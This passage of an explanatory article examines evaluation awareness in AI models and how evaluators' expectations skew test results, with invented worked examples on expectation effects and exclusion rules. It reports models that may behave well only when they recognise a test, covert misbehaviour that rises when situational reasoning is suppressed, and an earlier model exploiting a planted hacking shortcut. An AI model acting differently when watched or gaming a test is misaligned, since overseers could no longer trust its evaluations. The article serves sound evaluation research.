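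A direct question is itself a demand characteristic, because it raises the possibility of a test. The AUROC doesn't change if the question raises a model's suspicion of every transcript equally, but it will be wrong if the question mainly raises suspicion of ambiguous real conversations. Li and colleagues say their method can't rule this out. They also have to assume the models answer honestly.

### Reports from the companies

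Recent system cards suggest that evaluation awareness is common, though they measure it in different ways. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and said the model did not always state it. Anthropic also reported significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier figures on how often models show signs of thinking they are being tested. Translating a model's internal activity into words revealed such signs in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts. These percentages come from different tests and methods, so they don't form a trend.

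OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a broader category, "metagaming", for written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A model can reason about its grade without believing that it is in a safety test. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to say that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider this lack of failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

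### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for companies, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. In preliminary tests it found no severe misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo thought it would need substantial and lengthy further experiments to learn much, so it declined to give a formal assessment. According to the statement in Anthropic's system card, Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment.

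Apollo did not have to show that awareness had changed the model's behaviour, because a well-behaved model and one that behaves well only in tests would probably have produced the same results. The UK institute faced the same problem with the same model but chose to report that it had found no sabotage, with a warning that evaluation awareness complicated the result.

Some experiments have altered a model's awareness of being tested to see how its behaviour changes. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test. This changed how often models complied with harmful requests and went along with stereotypes, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour and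 adding such reasoning reduced it.

Weaker evidence comes from correlations. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. But a crudely harmful request is easy both to refuse and to recognise as a test, so the mention may not have caused the refusal.

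There is also evidence that the remarks themselves have very little effect. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted or removed sentences about being tested partway through the written reasoning of open-weight models. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) reports that this had only a limited effect on behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) retrained two small models on harmful advice and measured how their behaviour shifted. The shift was as large on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others.

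These findings are compatible if a model can recognise a test without saying so, because deleting a sentence that expresses this recognition doesn't remove the recognition itself. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal signs of recognition with written ones in six open-weight models. A measure of each model's internal activity could distinguish benchmark questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to benchmark questions showed no sign of awareness, and the internal measure barely predicted which responses would (the correlation was below 0.19). Real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in style and subject, so part of the internal signal may reflect those differences. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model is unaware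 of a test just because it doesn't mention it.

OpenAI planted a shortcut in a hacking test of GPT-6 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to use the shortcut most of the time, but Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026), a post on LessWrong, objects that the test was probably easy to recognise and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. That weakens the result, but if only those runs were affected, Astra should have tried the shortcut in some of the others. The objection therefore depends on Astra having recognised the test in the other runs too, without writing it down.

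### Stating opposite expectations

Lisa Lit falsely told dog handlers where targets were, and their alerts clustered there. An evaluator can run a similar test on a model by asking it the same questions twice, with wording that implies opposite expected results, and measuring how much the answers shift towards the result each wording implies.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model avoids risk. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The test has 200 questions, each a choice between a certain payment and a gamble. The evaluator runs it with three versions of the prompt. The first says before each question, "This study tests our prediction that AI models avoid risk." The second changes only "avoid" to "seek", and the third, neutral version makes no prediction. The model chooses the certain payment in 116 of the 200 questions (58%) with the neutral prompt, 142 (71%) with the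 "avoid" prompt and 98 (49%) with the "seek" prompt.

The expectation effect is

*D* = 71% − 49% = 22 percentage points

Question by question, the model follows the prediction in 56 cases, choosing the certain payment under "avoid" and the gamble under "seek". In 12 cases it does the reverse, and in 132 its choice stays the same. With *b* = 56, *c* = 12 and *n* = 200, the standard error of *D* is

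√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(68 − 9.68) / 200 ≈ 3.8 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 14.5 to 29.5 points. From the neutral score alone, the model would seem to prefer safety slightly, but one sentence about what the evaluator expects can push its score to either side of 50%. The evaluator should publish all three scores to show how easily the model's preference moves.

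Running the "avoid" version twice would help to explain a difference like this, because it would show how often the model's answer changes between identical runs. Kaplan makes a similar check by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by noise.

The evaluator should also write several versions of each prediction, since models can react to trivial changes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that changing details such as option labels can alter models' answers over 70% of the time. *SyPS* (2026), a study of flattery, compared prompts that invited agreement with a neutral one, then tested two paraphrases of some of the prompts to see whether the effect kept the same direction. If every "avoid" wording produces more safe choices than every "seek" wording, the difference is unlikely to be an accident of phrasing.

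A large *D* could still mean that the model treats a prediction as an instruction, which is Bose's problem again. A small *D* shows only that these sentences had little effect, and subtler cues may remain. The method also works badly for questions with a right answer, because a sentence such as "we expect models to miss the error" reveals that there is an error.

Both versions of the prompt announce a study, so *D* can't measure the effect of evaluation awareness. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring it by presenting the same task in settings that look like tests and in settings that look like ordinary use, then subtracting the rate of misbehavior in one from the rate in the other. An average over both settings would hide the difference. A model that misbehaves in every ordinary setting and never in a test has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

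The same scoring rule has to apply in both settings, or a change in the grader could look like a change in the model. Some tests have no ordinary equivalent, and for those Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave open how far the result applies to real use.

### Decisions that lean one way

An evaluator can get the result they expect without giving the model any cue. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording of the prompt. An evaluator who expects a higher score tries ten wordings and reports the best result, reasoning that the other prompts were badly written. By chance alone, the best score will average about 67%. Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models, checks for a statistically significant difference after each of five equal batches, and stops on finding one. The rate of false findings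 then rises from 5% to about 14%.

The format of a question can matter even more than chance. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that offering multiple-choice options instead of an open question significantly changed four models' answers in about half of the economic games they tried. They also reviewed 12 published studies that ran economic experiments on language models, which differed widely in such choices.

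When a language model runs the test, the evaluator can pass on an expectation through the model's instructions. In the UK institute's case study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and simulated the tools, and was told that its ultimate goal was to find misalignment. It sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them more troubling. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve students' homework for them, which the tested models sometimes refused to do. The pressure to find misalignment affected the results. When the researchers removed it, refusals among the tested models fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a preview of Opus 4.5.

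The same model could also go back and restart a conversation, often because the tested model had refused or mentioned a test. Counting only the final attempt would leave out many mentions of a test, so Souly and colleagues counted them in the final attempt, in any attempt, and as an average over all attempts.

An evaluator's expectations can also affect which answers they exclude. In an invented example, two models each get 200 questions. Model K answers 130 correctly, gets 50 wrong and refuses 20. Model R answers 136 correctly and gets 64 wrong. If refusals count as failures, Model R wins by 68% to 65%. If the evaluator leaves them out, Model K wins by 72% to 68%. Both rules are defensible, but an evaluator who expects one model to win may find the rule that favors it more convincing.

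Only four of the 12 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how many answers were invalid. Bose nearly missed a finding among the invalid answers in an experiment on favouritism between groups. The software had classed the model's refusals as unreadable because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes. After correcting this, Bose found that refusal rates varied from 0% to 24% between conditions, and treated that variation as the experiment's main result.

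### Settling the choices beforehand

Before seeing any results, an evaluator can publish a dated plan that sets out the prompts, the number of runs, the rules for exclusions and the main comparison. Even an imperfect plan is useful. Bose chose a formula in advance for scoring how closely models matched people, then dropped it after seeing the data because it hid the differences between experiments. Because the original formula and the data are public, a reader can apply the formula and see what difference the change made.

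A plan of this kind has changed at least one result in AI testing. In *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace* (2026), Jonnalagadda told models explicitly that they were being evaluated. He at first found a 22-point effect in a Qwen3 model that seemed to come from the model saying in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. He then registered a plan and repeated the analysis on a separate sample, and the effect disappeared. The new sample was much of the reason, because a chance result seldom happens twice, but the plan also made it hard to recover the effect by changing the analysis. This is one draft report by one researcher, so it shows that the problem is real but not how common it is.

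Kaplan used new material for a similar reason. A preliminary run covered seven aspects of alignment, and he chose the two with the clearest shifts for the main study. He wrote new questions for both and reported only the results from the new questions. This excludes first-run questions that may have shown a shift by chance, but the two aspects are still the ones most likely to show a shift, so they don't represent all seven.

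Outside evaluators have less reason to want a particular model to pass, but they may have other interests, such as a reputation for finding problems or continued access to a company's models. It is hard to tell from published results how much independence matters. The UK institute found that Opus 4.6 refused 26% of safety research tasks, and Anthropic found 14%, but they used different tasks, so we can't tell from the gap who was more lenient. To find out, each would have to analyze the same set of responses before seeing the other's conclusions.

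The people who analyse the scores can also work without knowing which model is which, like masked graders. They decide what to exclude, which statistical method to use and how to word the main conclusion before they learn the names. In the invented example, they would decide how to handle refusals knowing the models only as K and R. This works less well if one model is well known for refusing, because the analysts might guess which it is.

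The studies by Bose, Souly and Li don't compare masked analysts with ones who know the names, so they can't show how often masking would change a conclusion. An evaluator could measure this cheaply by giving the same scores to two groups of analysts, one with the true names and one with the names swapped. If the groups choose different exclusions or reach different conclusions about the same numbers, the names caused at least some of the difference, provided each group has enough analysts to rule out ordinary disagreement as the cause.
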